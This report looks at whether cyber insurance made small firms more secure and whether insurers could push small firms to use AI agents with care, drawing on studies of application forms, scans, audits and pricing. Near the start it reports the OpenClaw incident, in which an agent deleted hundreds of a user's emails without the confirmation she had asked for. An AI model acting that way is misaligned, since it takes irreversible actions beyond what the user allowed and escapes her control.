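# Insurers and AI Agent Safeguards in Small Firms: Evidence from Cyber Insurance

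## How insurance could change what a small firm does with AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending email or making payments, with little or no human approval of each step. Small firms have begun to use agents built by other companies, and few of these firms employ anyone responsible for safety. Some people who study AI policy hope that insurers will make up for this. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to ask how the firm plans to prevent one, to charge more if the plan is weak, and to refuse coverage if it is bad enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research institute GovAI, credits insurance with helping earlier ventures, from maritime trade to nuclear power, in part by spreading good practice.

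People once had the same hope for cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking, data theft and computer failure. Insurers have sold it since the mid-to-late 1990s, so there is a record to examine. The questions are whether it made small firms more secure and, if so, whether the same methods would make them more careful with AI agents.

An incident from February 2026 illustrates the kind of accident in question. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read email, manage a calendar and execute commands. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox without asking, although she had told it to confirm before acting. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue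 on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an intergovernmental register of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue suspected that her real inbox was too big, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent software compresses the earlier text to make room. If she is right, the instruction to ask first was lost in that compression. This is a user's diagnosis, and Yue said there was a part she had not figured out. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files.

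The case matters for insurance because no criminal took part, the user was an expert whose trial run had gone well, and her main safeguard was a sentence of text that the software could lose. An insurer also has to price the difficulty of reconstructing what an agent did and why. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that this was hard in this case because agents leave little record and do not behave the same way every time.

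### How many small firms use agents

Most surveys don't separate agents from other kinds of AI, so figures for agents are scarce. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is an exception. It covered 3,500 firms with at least five staff between February and May 2025 and found that 16% used some form of AI. Of those users, 7% had agents, or about one firm in a hundred overall. The interviewers asked for whoever oversaw technology at the firm, so they will have missed agents that employees had set up on their own.

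OpenClaw did not exist in the spring of 2025, and the true figure is very probably higher now. The government repeated the survey in early 2026, with 3,503 interviews, for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). The share of firms using AI of any kind had doubled to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). That share includes chatbots and all other AI, so the doubling does not show how fast the use of agents grew.

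The other usable estimate comes from *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), which surveyed about 2,000 firms with fewer than 250 staff in twelve OECD countries around the turn of 2026. About 61% used AI, but only 3.6% of those users, or roughly 2% of all the firms that answered, had agents. They used them mainly for jobs with several steps, such as handling bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns. The sample is unrepresentative because the respondents were customers of online platforms and about three quarters of the answers on AI use came from Japan. Firms that already trade through online platforms should be ahead of the average small firm, so 2% is probably too high for that winter.

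Much larger figures also circulate, but they measure AI use in general, not the use of agents. In June 2026 the UK's statistics office, the ONS, found AI in use at 28% of firms with fewer than ten staff and 49% of firms with 250 or more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% for American firms of all sizes, while *Empowering Small Business* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports 66% for small businesses alone. The ONS explains that part of such gaps comes from the question, because asking executives whether their firm uses any AI at all gives higher figures than asking about its use in particular functions. A florist who drafts adverts with a chatbot reads the draft before anyone else sees it, while the risk with an agent begins when nobody checks its work first.

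Roughly 1% to 2% of small firms had an AI agent in 2025 and early 2026, and the share has risen by an unknown amount since. Insurers learn mostly from claims, and there are few claims when few firms use agents. This is the main reason to look at cyber insurance, where insurers already have claims to learn from.

### An accountancy practice with one agent

An invented accountancy practice of 15 people can serve as an example. Its agent reads the shared mailbox, updates client records and prepares payments, which a partner releases in a batch at the end of the day. The practice got the agent from a software vendor, which rents the underlying AI model from one of the large AI companies. Nobody at the practice has safety or security in their job description, and a local IT company comes when something breaks.

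The practice would not be unusual in this respect. In the survey by Bianchini and colleagues, 46% of firms had minimal or no digital security measures. Only 13% regularly reviewed which staff could access which systems, and 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least once a year. Firms that don't review their employees' access are unlikely to review what an AI agent can access.

The agent could misread an email and overwrite a year of a client's records, or send one client's tax return to another client. A fraudster could also pose as a supplier and send new bank details, the agent could add them to the payment batch, and a tired partner could release the batch. The practice would be responsible in each case. According to Li, AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, and the law attributes their actions to their owners.

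### From application to claim

The practice would normally start with a broker, who knows which insurers cover firms like this one and takes the application to them. A partner fills in a form about the business and its security. The insurer then decides whether to cover the practice, at what price and on what terms. This is called underwriting. The practice usually pays the price, or premium, yearly. The terms include a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the practice pays itself; a coverage limit, the most the insurer will pay; and exclusions, clauses that list kinds of loss the policy does not cover.

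The insurer has its own insurer, called a reinsurer, which takes on part of the risk in return for part of the premiums. The practice will never deal with the reinsurer, but an insurer that cannot find reinsurance for some kind of loss will be reluctant to cover much of it.

Policies distinguish between a firm's own losses and claims by others. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, describe how cyber insurance first covered claims by others, such as customers whose data had leaked, and later expanded until a typical policy also covered the firm's own business interruption and data recovery. Suppose the fraudster's false bank details cost a client £80,000, which the client claims from the practice, and the practice also loses £10,000 of its own money restoring its records. If the policy covers both, with a deductible of £5,000 and a limit of £250,000,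 the insurer pays £85,000. If the total were £400,000, the insurer would pay £250,000 and the practice would pay the rest.

The policy may not cover both. The practice must report the loss, and the insurer checks it against the policy's wording, often while lawyers and computer specialists chosen by the insurer are already working on the incident. An accountant's professional liability policy pays when a client suffers from bad work, and a cyber policy pays when computer systems fail or someone breaks into them. If an agent mishandles a client's money by mistake, the loss could fall under either policy or neither. GovAI argues that insurers already cover a good deal of agent risk in ordinary policies without having priced it, because the policies neither name the risk nor exclude it, which is known as silent cover. Exclusions are also becoming more common, and a few insurers have begun to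 sell policies written for AI agents.

At the end of the year the policy comes up for renewal, and the insurer can ask its questions again and change the price.

### Why the insurer cares how the practice behaves

Once the practice has cover, a partner who skims the payment batch is risking mostly the insurer's money, because the deductible is only £5,000 of the £90,000 at stake. Insured firms tend to take less care because the insurer bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. It is the most direct reason to fear that insurance could make agents less safe. Deductibles and limits exist partly to reduce moral hazard by leaving some of the loss with the firm.

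Before a policy begins, an insurer faces adverse selection, the tendency of riskier firms to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. For example, a practice whose agent has already sent two payments to the wrong account has more reason than most to want cover, and the insurer does not know about those errors. If many such firms buy, claims rise, the insurer has to raise the price for everyone, and careful firms start to drop out. Questions on the application form are the obvious remedy, provided that firms answer truthfully and their answers are related to the risk.

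Insurance works because only a few policyholders have large losses in a typical year. Correlated losses undermine this because they hit many policyholders at once, through a shared supplier or weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused critical failures in its customers' Windows systems. Pain and Romanosky note that, by the company's own figures, 99% of them were running again by the end of the day, but Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. AI agents carry a similar risk because a few companies supply the models that most of them use. If an update made the practice's agent worse at spotting false bank details, thousands of other firms could have the same problem at the same time, and a partner at the practice could not have prevented it by being careful.

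### Five tools, and the chain they depend on

An insurer has five ways to influence what the practice does:

- It can ask questions before it offers cover, which may alert a partner to a safeguard that nobody had thought of.
- It can set the premium lower for firms that take more care.
- It can refuse firms that lack some minimum requirement.
- It can help during the policy year, for instance with a warning about a newly discovered weakness or a specialist on the telephone.
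- It can learn from claims which measures prevent losses, and change its questions, prices and refusals to match.

None of this improves safety by itself. Take one plausible safeguard, a cap on the size of any payment that the agent can prepare, enforced by the bank so that the agent cannot forget it. For insurance to deserve the credit for a loss that the cap prevents, five things have to be true:

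1. The practice buys cover.
2. The insurer asks for the right measure, here the cap.
3. The practice adopts it, and keeps it after the form has gone in.
4. The measure works.
5. The practice would not have adopted it anyway.

The effect of insurance on safety can shrink quickly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 practices with agents buy cover. Insurers ask 100 of them for a cap, and 60 set one. At 20 of those 60, the cap is too high to stop anything, and half of the other 40 would have set a cap anyway. Insurance has then made 20 practices safer, or 2% of the total. Twice as many buyers would double that number, other things being equal, but it would be zero if the caps didn't work, however many practices bought cover.

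The last condition is the hardest to check. Careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, which would make insured firms look safer than uninsured ones even if insurers did nothing for them. Adverse selection would make insured firms look less safe, because firms that expect more losses have more reason to buy insurance. Simply comparing the two groups cannot separate these effects from the effect of anything the insurer did.

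The links between insurance and a small firm's safeguards may well be weak. Pain and Romanosky wrote for the Geneva Association, an industry body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies and which has no motive to exaggerate insurers' failings. They make a generous case for cyber insurance, reporting that payouts covered close to 70% of what incidents cost small and medium-sized policyholders in data from the United States, Canada and Britain. But they concede that insurers' larger role in raising security is not fully realised, least of all among small firms, few of which buy cover. They add that most insurers still struggle to assess the risk, in part because they see little of a client's internal systems.

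The evidence on cyber insurance therefore has to be judged separately for each link. For example, a finding that insured firms keep more backups than other firms is relevant to adoption, but it doesn't show whether the backups reduced losses or whether the firms already had them before an insurer asked.

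## What insurers ask and what they can see for themselves

On an application for cyber insurance, the partner at the accountancy practice would first enter its turnover, headcount and line of work, estimate how many people's personal data it holds, and list any earlier incidents. The partner would then answer questions about security controls, the measures that protect computer systems. These questions cover whether the practice uses anti-virus software, encrypts sensitive data, keeps daily offline backups of critical data, and installs important updates at least once a month. The partner knows the turnover but has to ask the local IT company for most of the other answers, and then signs to confirm them.

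In *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, Adriko and Nurse (2024) searched the web for cyber insurance application forms from Britain, the United States and Australia and analysed 68 of them, dated 2016 to 2023. The forms had an average of 26 questions on security, but some had fewer than five, and one, from the insurer AXIS, had 168. One Australian firm had separate forms for corporations and for small and medium-sized businesses.

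Insurers keep forms short for small firms because of cost and competition. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), Nurse, Axon and colleagues held a focus group with 12 professionals based in Britain, including underwriters, actuaries and claims specialists. Participants said that an insurer may meet a large client's head of security and go through detailed reports. There are too many small firms for that, and many would see such scrutiny as a reason to go elsewhere, so the insurer may have only the form. A claims specialist called the number of questions a trade-off, because asking too many is "too onerous" and asking too few comes "back to bite you".

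A single focus group, sponsored by AXIS, is weak evidence, but interviews with nine British underwriters gave similar results. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight of the nine used application forms and seven telephoned applicants, while three used external audits and only one sent anyone to the site.

### What the forms cover and miss

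Adriko and Nurse compared the forms with three published security standards, including Cyber Essentials, a short list of basic controls backed by the British government. The table gives their figures for the share of forms with at least one question on each topic.

| Topic | Forms with a question |
|---|---|
| Firewalls | 84% |
| Encryption | 81% |
| Protection from malicious software | 79% |
| Security updates | 74% |
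| Secure settings on devices and software | 69% |
| Control of who can access what | 60% |
| Written security policy | 50% |
| Managing a security incident | 40% |
| Recovery after an incident | 4% |

The last figure looks worse than it is, because the standard behind it counts backups as protection, and many forms had questions on backups. The figure mostly reflects a lack of questions about plans for getting the business running again. Insurers often supply specialists after an incident, which may be why they don't ask about these plans.

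An earlier comparison, *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017), examined 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016 and found gaps that are harder to excuse. Of the forms, 23 had questions on malicious software and 19 had questions on backups. None had a question that matched the controls recommended by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, on keeping an inventory of devices and software or on limiting administrator accounts. CIS puts both among the first things a firm should do. A firm can't update a laptop it has lost track of, and a thief with an administrator's password can usually do far more damage than one with a clerk's, because administrator accounts can install programs and switch off protections.

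The questions on backups were also shallow. Fourteen forms covered weekly backups, but only five covered whether anybody had tried to restore data from them, and none fully covered keeping a copy that the firm's own systems cannot reach. A firm needs that copy if ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, spreads through its network. Some of the later forms included a question on offline or isolated copies.

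Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers concentrate on the losses they pay for, which may not be the ones that most worry security specialists. Some omissions may also be harmless. For example, an insurer may not need to ask whether a firm keeps an inventory of its laptops, because a firm that can truthfully report security software on every laptop must have some idea of how many it has. A published standard is expert opinion about what works, so failing to ask about one of its controls is a fault only if that control would have prevented losses, and claims data are needed to establish that.

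Adriko and Nurse think the application form can be a gentle introduction to security for a small firm. Some forms explain technical terms or link to Cyber Essentials, and one came with an offer of free anti-virus software that the applicant had to install within 30 days. This is plausible, though a form with four questions can't teach much. Both studies examined forms and not the firms that filled them in, so they cannot show that anybody adopted a control after reading about it.

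### From purchase to renewal

The professionals in the focus group said they collected little or no data between the start of a policy and its renewal. They mainly wanted to know about big changes to the business, such as a takeover, but a client often had to report an acquisition only if it exceeded a threshold of perhaps 15% of revenue. One underwriter gave the example of a university that buys a small payment processor. The university's risk changes a great deal, but the purchase is too small to report.

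An insurer could miss an AI agent even more easily. If the practice applied for cover in January and gave an agent access to its mailbox in March, a clause about acquisitions would not require it to tell the insurer. The insurer would find out at renewal if the renewal form had a question about agents. Some renewal applications, even from large clients, covered only whether the business had changed or made any claims.

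One underwriter in the group argued that a firm that had made no improvements in a year should pay more, because attackers' methods would have advanced. Another replied that no insurer could charge more for this, and the first conceded that a competitor would offer last year's price.

An insurer learns a great deal about a firm after a claim. According to Nurse and colleagues, claims staff compare the answers on the form with what the firm was actually doing, and the specialists who deal with the incident see how the business runs. Much of this detail then went unused, because the shared platform where the participants stored claims had no easy way to record the type of attack. Insurers need that information to learn which questions predict losses.

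### How a truthful yes can mislead

On these forms, insurers often ask whether a control exists but rarely whether it works. A firm can give all its staff security training and tick the box, even if more of them fall for each successive test email. Some questions are also poorly worded. On one form, applicants had to say whether they "regularly" installed updates, with no definition of "regularly". Another specified monthly updates, so a literal-minded applicant who installed them every two weeks might have answered no.

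The most important example is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Suppose all 15 people at the practice confirm their email logins with a code from their phones, but two other accounts lack MFA. The IT company uses one, an administrator account, to repair the practice's computers remotely. The AI agent uses the other, and it has no phone to receive a code. A partner who is asked whether the practice uses MFA will naturally answer yes, since 15 of the 17 accounts (88%) have it. But the two exceptions have wider access than most of the staff, and a thief could get into either one with just its password.

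Herzenstein (2026) writes in *No MFA, No Policy*, an article for a company that sells login software, that gaps like these are common, typically for remote connections, old programs and accounts that no human logs into. Herzenstein also cites a 2023 finding by the insurance broker Marsh that MFA helped only where it covered all critical data, all remote logins and all administrator accounts.

By 2025, asking applicants whether they had MFA had lost most of its value for telling them apart. Marsh compared the claims of thousands of organisations with their answers to a questionnaire that doubles as an insurance application. The share with MFA was approaching 90% to 100%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that near-universal adoption has made MFA "less of a differentiator".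 If 95 of 100 applicants answer yes, but 40 of those have MFA on only some accounts, the question identifies the five who answered no but doesn't distinguish the 40 from the 55 who have it on every account.

Insurers therefore need to know where a firm uses MFA and what kind it is. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), a press release from the broker Marsh, singles out MFA that resists phishing (the use of fake messages and websites to steal logins). A criminal can set up a fake site that passes everything the victim types, including the code from their phone, to the real site, and so log in as the victim. A security key that responds only to the real web address prevents this.

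Nearly all applicants may have answered yes because insurers pushed firms to adopt MFA, because firms adopted it for other reasons, or because applicants learned which answer gets them cover. Nobody verified the answers. The clients of a global broker also aren't typical of small firms, many of which had little or no digital security in the survey by Bianchini and colleagues. Marsh's data therefore don't show that nearly every 15-person business has MFA.

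Applicants still differ on other questions. The share that reported managing administrator rights on desktop computers fell from 35% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, according to Herzenstein, citing Marsh's report. The early forms neglected administrator rights, among other subjects.

### What an outside scan shows

Insurers can verify some of what applicants tell them by using an outside scan. This is an automated check of the systems a firm exposes to the internet, made without access to its internal network. Some insurers in the focus group used scans from the security rating companies BitSight and SecurityScorecard.

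A study of 129 French maritime organisations gives a good idea of what such a scan covers. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) used thirteen sets of checks, all of which relied on information already open to the public. They covered, among other things:

- whether the organisation's email settings make it hard for a stranger to send messages in its name
- whether its websites have valid security certificates
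- which of its machines accept connections from the internet, and whether they run software with known weaknesses
- whether documents, passwords or cloud storage are open to anybody who looks

To find known weaknesses, the scanner reads the short text that many machines send out to identify their software and version, then looks up that version in a public list of flaws. Scanning costs little per firm and does not depend on the applicant's honesty or knowledge. An insurer can also repeat the scan during the policy year and warn the firm about what it finds. A scan of the practice might show that criminals could easily forge its email address, which matters because it sends clients payment instructions.

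The French team still checked every finding by hand and removed false alarms. An insurer with thousands of small policyholders may not be able to afford that.

A scan also misses a lot. It cannot show whether last night's backup worked, whether the IT company's account has MFA, or who approves the payments that the AI agent prepares. *Towards AI-enabled Cyber Threat Assessment in the Health Sector* (2024) points out that outsourced services are difficult to include automatically, even where the organisation is liable for them. A small firm may rent nearly everything, from email to accounting software, leaving little more than a website to scan.

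Scans can miss even systems on the open internet. Each machine has about 65,000 numbered entry points, or ports, and most services use a few standard ones. The scanning company Censys estimates that it sees 98% of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports (Durumeric et al., 2025). These figures are for the older and still common type of internet address.

### Whose machines are they?

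Before scanning a firm, the insurer or its contractor has to work out which machines belong to the firm. A common method is to search WHOIS, the public register of who holds which internet addresses. Angelova, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2026), in *'I'm the mess that you wanted'*, tested this method on Dutch municipalities, 292 of which had reported their own addresses to a security team that serves local government. The researchers searched for the Dutch word for municipality in the register and in a commercial database that draws on it. They then removed obvious mistakes and compared the results with the municipalities' lists.

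The search attributed 383,831 addresses to municipalities, but 62% of these were not on the lists. It also missed 42% of the addresses on the lists. Nearly a third of the missed addresses were in a single block registered to an internet provider, because the block's entry did not show that municipalities were using it. The search was least accurate for small municipalities, those with fewer than 50,000 inhabitants, where on average 91% of the addresses it attributed were wrong.

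These errors carried over into the security findings. The team found 221 machines with known weaknesses among the addresses from the register, and 67 among the addresses on the municipalities' own lists. Only 14 machines appeared in both groups. An insurer that relied on this method would have blamed municipalities for 207 machines they did not recognise as theirs and missed 53 machines they had listed.

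The lists are imperfect. Some municipalities had not updated theirs since 2013, and some of the "wrong" addresses may belong to equipment they had forgotten or never reported. Angelova and colleagues also tested only one simple keyword search, while a commercial rating company may combine several methods. Starting from a firm's website address is easier and avoids much of the problem. A 15-person practice probably has no internet addresses registered in its own name, because it uses its provider's. For a firm like that, the more likely error is that the scan misses its machines entirely.

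Both the form and the scan therefore leave an insurer poorly informed about a small firm's internal controls, so the consequences of a false answer on the form matter.

### When an answer proves false

The best-known dispute is *Travelers v. International Control Services*. International Control Services stated on its insurance application that it used MFA for administrative and privileged access. According to Herzenstein, MFA protected only its firewall, and ransomware attackers got in through an administrator account that lacked it. Travelers sued in a federal court in Illinois on 6 July 2022 to have the policy voided from the start. Seven weeks later, both sides agreed that the policy had never been valid.

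Lawyers call this rescission, and it is harsher than refusing a claim because the firm also loses its cover for every other loss. The case did not set a precedent, though, because the policyholder chose to settle before the court ruled on whether the false answer justified rescission.

Ransomware paralysed municipal services in the City of Hamilton, Ontario, for weeks in February 2024. The city had MFA in some places, but many departments lacked it, and a staff report later identified this as "a root cause" of the breach. By Herzenstein's account, the policy did not cover losses with that root cause, and about C$5 million in claims went unpaid. The outcome did not depend on a lie by the city. The recovery cost C$18.3 million in total, so even full payment of those claims would have left the city with most of the bill.

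A partner who hears of these cases has a good reason to check the form before signing it. But Hamilton is a city, and two disputes are little evidence of how often insurers refuse small claims for the same reason. The penalty also comes after the damage, too late to prevent it, and it can be as severe for a firm that misunderstood a question as for one that lied. Herzenstein notes that in many jurisdictions an insurer doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

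### When checking pays for the insurer

An insurer that wants to catch false answers has to pay for the investigation. Panda and colleagues built a mathematical model of the decision to investigate. Some firms have a certain control and others don't, but any firm can claim the discount for having it, and the insurer grants the discount without checking. If a breach later causes a loss *l*, the insurer can either pay the claim or spend an amount *a* on an audit that reveals whether the firm lied, and refuse the claim if it did.

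Suppose that every firm claims the discount and that a share φ of them really have the control. An audit then uncovers a lie with probability 1 − φ and saves the insurer *l* each time, so it saves (1 − φ)*l* on average. That is more than it costs if

φ < (*l* − *a*) / *l*

Panda and colleagues used a typical loss of $170,000 and audit costs of $5,000 to $100,000. At the lowest audit cost, never auditing is the insurer's best choice only if it believes that more than 97% of its policyholders have the control. At the highest cost, that threshold drops to 41%. If the insurer never audits, even firms without the control can safely claim the discount.

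Below the threshold, the insurer does best to audit claims at random, just often enough to cancel out the gain from lying. Auditing every claim would waste money because no firm would lie, but every firm would lie if there were no audits. With the model's premium of $3,630 and 1.5% chance of a breach, a 25% discount would require auditing roughly 36% of claims, if firms care only about their average costs. Fewer audits would be enough to deter firms that dislike risk.

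The threshold weakens small firms' incentive to be honest, because their claims are often small and so less likely to be worth auditing. A £5,000 audit of a £10,000 claim is worthwhile only if the insurer suspects more than half the claimants of dishonesty, and the same audit is never worthwhile on a £4,000 claim.

The model probably understates the case for audits, however, because Panda and colleagues assume that liars are as common among firms with a breach as among all policyholders. They also assume that a control such as a firewall cuts the chance of a breach by 80%, so firms that lie about having one should be breached more often. Suppose 1,000 firms say they have a firewall and 100 of them are lying. If the chance of a breach is 1.5% for the liars and 0.3% for the rest, the expected number of breaches is 1.5 among the liars and 2.7 among the others. About 36% of insurance claims would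 then come from liars, not 10%. A check may also cost much less than $5,000 when the insurer's specialists are already working on the firm's systems.

In 2019 Panda and colleagues knew of only one case of an insurer refusing a cyber claim because the firm had not followed the security practices in its contract. They inferred that most insurers never audited, but acknowledged that some refusals may have ended in private settlements.

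### Checking answers before the policy begins

Insurers and firms would both benefit from correcting a wrong answer before an incident. In November 2025 CIS and CyberAcuView launched Control Assist, a tool for small and medium-sized firms. CyberAcuView is an organisation supported by large cyber insurers such as AIG, Chubb and Travelers. The tool matches common application questions to Implementation Group 1, CIS's basic list of controls, so a firm can see which control a question refers to and the insurer gets answers in standard terms.

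Control Assist also addresses unverified answers. CIS (2025) shared the questions with eight technology companies, including Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike, which identified which answers their own products could confirm automatically. For example, if the practice's security software can report which computers it protects, the partner no longer has to guess.

This works only for questions that a participating product can answer. CIS's *Control Assist* cautions that a control may be in place even if it isn't confirmed automatically, and someone may just need to confirm it by hand. In a practice whose IT company uses other products, the partner filling in the form would again have to do this. CIS mentioned lower premiums only as a future possibility, so the immediate benefit for a small firm was an easier application.

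## Premiums, coverage limits and refusals

Once the practice has answered the insurer's questions, the premium, the coverage limit and the threat of refusal could each give the practice a reason to improve its security. According to Panda and colleagues, policymakers in the United States and the European Union believed premium discounts could do this.

### How insurers calculate a premium

American insurers must file their pricing rules with state regulators for much of the insurance they sell, and the public can read the filings. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, and found 69 different sets of pricing rules.

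| Pricing method | Sets of rules |
|---|---|
| One flat rate for every firm | 15 |
| Flat rate that varies with a basic measure of hazard | 4 |
| Base rate adjusted for factors such as industry, limit and past claims | 11 |
| Base rate adjusted for such factors and for answers about security | 39 |

In 30 of the 69 sets of pricing rules (43%), a firm's answers about security did not affect the price. The 43% is a share of rule sets, so it doesn't show what share of firms paid a price calculated without those answers. Insurers also sell cyber cover in a more lightly regulated market, which these rules don't represent.

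Insurers charge flat rates mainly to small businesses. Slides on the same study by Romanosky and colleagues show how one insurer calculated its rate. The insurer assumed that 0.20% of policyholders would have a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, so its expected loss was $99.60 per policy. It wanted to keep 35% of the premium, so it divided $99.60 by 0.65 and charged $153. A similar calculation gave a premium of $227 for coverage of claims by others. A firm that bought both would pay $380, regardless of its industry or the quality of its security.

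Under the other method, the insurer looks up a base rate and multiplies it by a series of factors. A factor of 1 leaves the price unchanged and a factor of 0.9 reduces it by 10%. One Californian insurer used this formula, shown here with seven of its eleven factors:

Premium = (base rate for claims by others + base rate for own losses) × limit × deductible × type of data held × security infrastructure × governance and compliance × payment card controls × claims history

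The slides also include tables of actual rates and factors. In one, the base rate for a $1 million limit was $5,000 for any firm with assets of up to $100 million. Raising the limit to $5 million multiplied the price by 2.987. In another, the industry factor was 0.85 for accountancy firms and 1.20 for healthcare firms.

One Californian insurer had a security factor that depended on whether the firm had an information security policy (a set of rules for its staff and systems) and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year and kept it up to date.

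| Answers | Factor |
|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Yes to one | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| No to both | 1.10 to 1.20 |

These tables may come from different insurers, but together they allow a rough estimate of what an American version of the practice might have paid. With a limit of $1 million and every other factor at 1, its premium would be $5,000 × 0.85 = $4,250. The best security factor would reduce this to $3,400 and the worst would raise it to $5,100, a difference of $1,700 a year. The total effect of security can be larger because the insurer multiplies several factors related to it. For example, two factors that each range from 0.80 to 1.20 have a combined range of 0.64 to 1.44.

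A formula like this could therefore lower premiums considerably for firms with good security. But the practice could earn the best factor in the table by writing a policy and reviewing it every year, even if nobody followed it. The underwriter also had discretion within each band. Panda and colleagues likewise found that individual underwriters set discounts case by case, up to 25% of the premium.

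The insurers had little evidence for their prices. In 56 of the filings, they explained to the regulator how they had set them. Some used published surveys of computer crime, some relied on their underwriters' judgement, and some copied competitors. One had received no claims in three years. Another had based its forecast of cyber losses on ten years of claims from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money or benefits for others. The security factors probably rested on no better evidence than the base rates they multiplied.

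State law requires price differences to reflect real differences in risk, and one regulator told an insurer to keep separate records of its cyber losses and review its rates every year. Pricing may have improved since 2017 as claims accumulated, but Romanosky and colleagues found no substantial change in the length, style or composition of application forms over the decade they studied.

### Small premiums leave little room for discounts

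Many small firms pay much less than $4,250. An undated rate sheet from the American insurer AmTrust Financial has three fixed prices: $195 for a limit of $50,000, $295 for $100,000 and $425 for $250,000. A 25% discount on the most expensive option would save a firm $106 a year, which wouldn't pay for much security.

The sheet also shows that the headline limit can be misleading. Even the $250,000 option pays at most $10,000 for "cyber deception", the usual name for tricking a firm into sending money to a criminal. If the practice sent £80,000 to a fraudster who had supplied false bank details, it would probably bear most of the loss.

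National figures also point to small premiums. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of American state insurance regulators, counted about 4.37 million cyber policies in force in 2024 and $9.14 billion in premiums (NAIC, 2025). That is an average of at most about $2,100 per policy, and large companies raise the average. A 25% discount on $2,100 would be $525.

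Pain and Romanosky similarly argue that a firm is unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that would pay out only $100,000.

### Evidence from a broker's records

Sales records show what firms paid, rather than what an insurer could charge under its pricing rules. *Selection and Screening in Cyber Insurance Markets* (2025), by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, uses American records from one of the largest insurance brokers. Ning summarised the results for Pain and Romanosky.

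The data covered policies sold through the broker from 2019 to 2022. They included which firms had bought cyber insurance, which had suffered incidents, and how outside vendors had scored each firm's security using automated scans and similar data. Firms with past incidents or worse scores were more likely to buy cover.

This could be adverse selection, or it could be the result of insurers choosing to cover risky firms at higher prices. To separate the two, Ning used surveys in which the broker's clients had assessed their own security. With these, Ning could distinguish firms that intended to apply for cover from firms that obtained it, and estimate what predicted each outcome. The estimates use only 2021 and 2022, when the survey answers were most complete.

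Firms were more likely to want insurance if they had suffered an incident or their outside score had fallen. A firm's assessment of its own security was a statistically significant predictor of whether it obtained cover, but its outside score and size were not. Insurers seem to have relied on what applicants told them, although outside scores have some record of predicting incidents.

Small firms' security scores "did not meaningfully influence the premiums they paid". Small firms with recent incidents had higher coverage limits than others, which is odd if insurers use limits to penalise poor security. Perhaps these firms asked for more cover after an attack. In general, insurers limited their exposure by capping payouts, particularly for large firms, rather than by adjusting premiums to the risk.

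This suggests that a small firm would not have made its insurance noticeably cheaper by fixing the problems an outside scan can find. But the finding covers only outside scores, so a better answer on the application form might still have earned a discount. Ning's summary also doesn't give effect sizes, so the data might be compatible with a small discount. And the small clients of a very large broker may be much bigger than a 15-person practice.

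Ning offers several reasons why an insurer might sensibly have ignored the scores. Often only large insurers have access to them, and it takes time to establish whether they are reliable. Vendors also sometimes revise a score after an incident, so a researcher who later finds that low scores go with incidents may be using information the underwriter did not have when setting the price.

Moral hazard could also make insured firms look riskier. Ning tested for this and found no evidence that buying insurance led to worse security scores or made incidents more likely. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a security score measured from outside the firm would not change if the firm stopped testing its backups, and incidents are rare enough that a modest increase would be hard to detect.

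### Why insurers cap cover

Insurers have a reason to prefer coverage limits to price differences that has little to do with any one customer's security. In *The Supply of Cyber Risk Insurance*, Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2023) argue that cyber insurance requires an unusual amount of capital, the money an insurer holds in case claims exceed premiums, because a few losses are enormous, their probabilities are uncertain, and insurers have too little information about the firms they cover. Outside investors want a high return for taking on this risk, so insurers mostly use the limited capital within their own corporate group. The study supports this with evidence from a 2017 change in US tax rules that affected reinsurance from related companies abroad.

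An insurer in this position has to worry about how much it would owe if one event hit thousands of policyholders. Charging risky firms 20% more brings in more premium income but doesn't change that total, whereas halving every coverage limit could cut it by up to half.

A cap leaves the practice with some reason to avoid a very large loss. But if the insurer sets the same cap whether or not a firm has tested its backups, the cap does not reward testing.

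### Lying, admitting the gap or installing the control

In the auditing model by Panda and colleagues, firms decide how much to spend on security before they apply for insurance. The model therefore shows when a firm will be honest about a control, but not when a discount will lead it to install one. A simpler example can include the choice to install.

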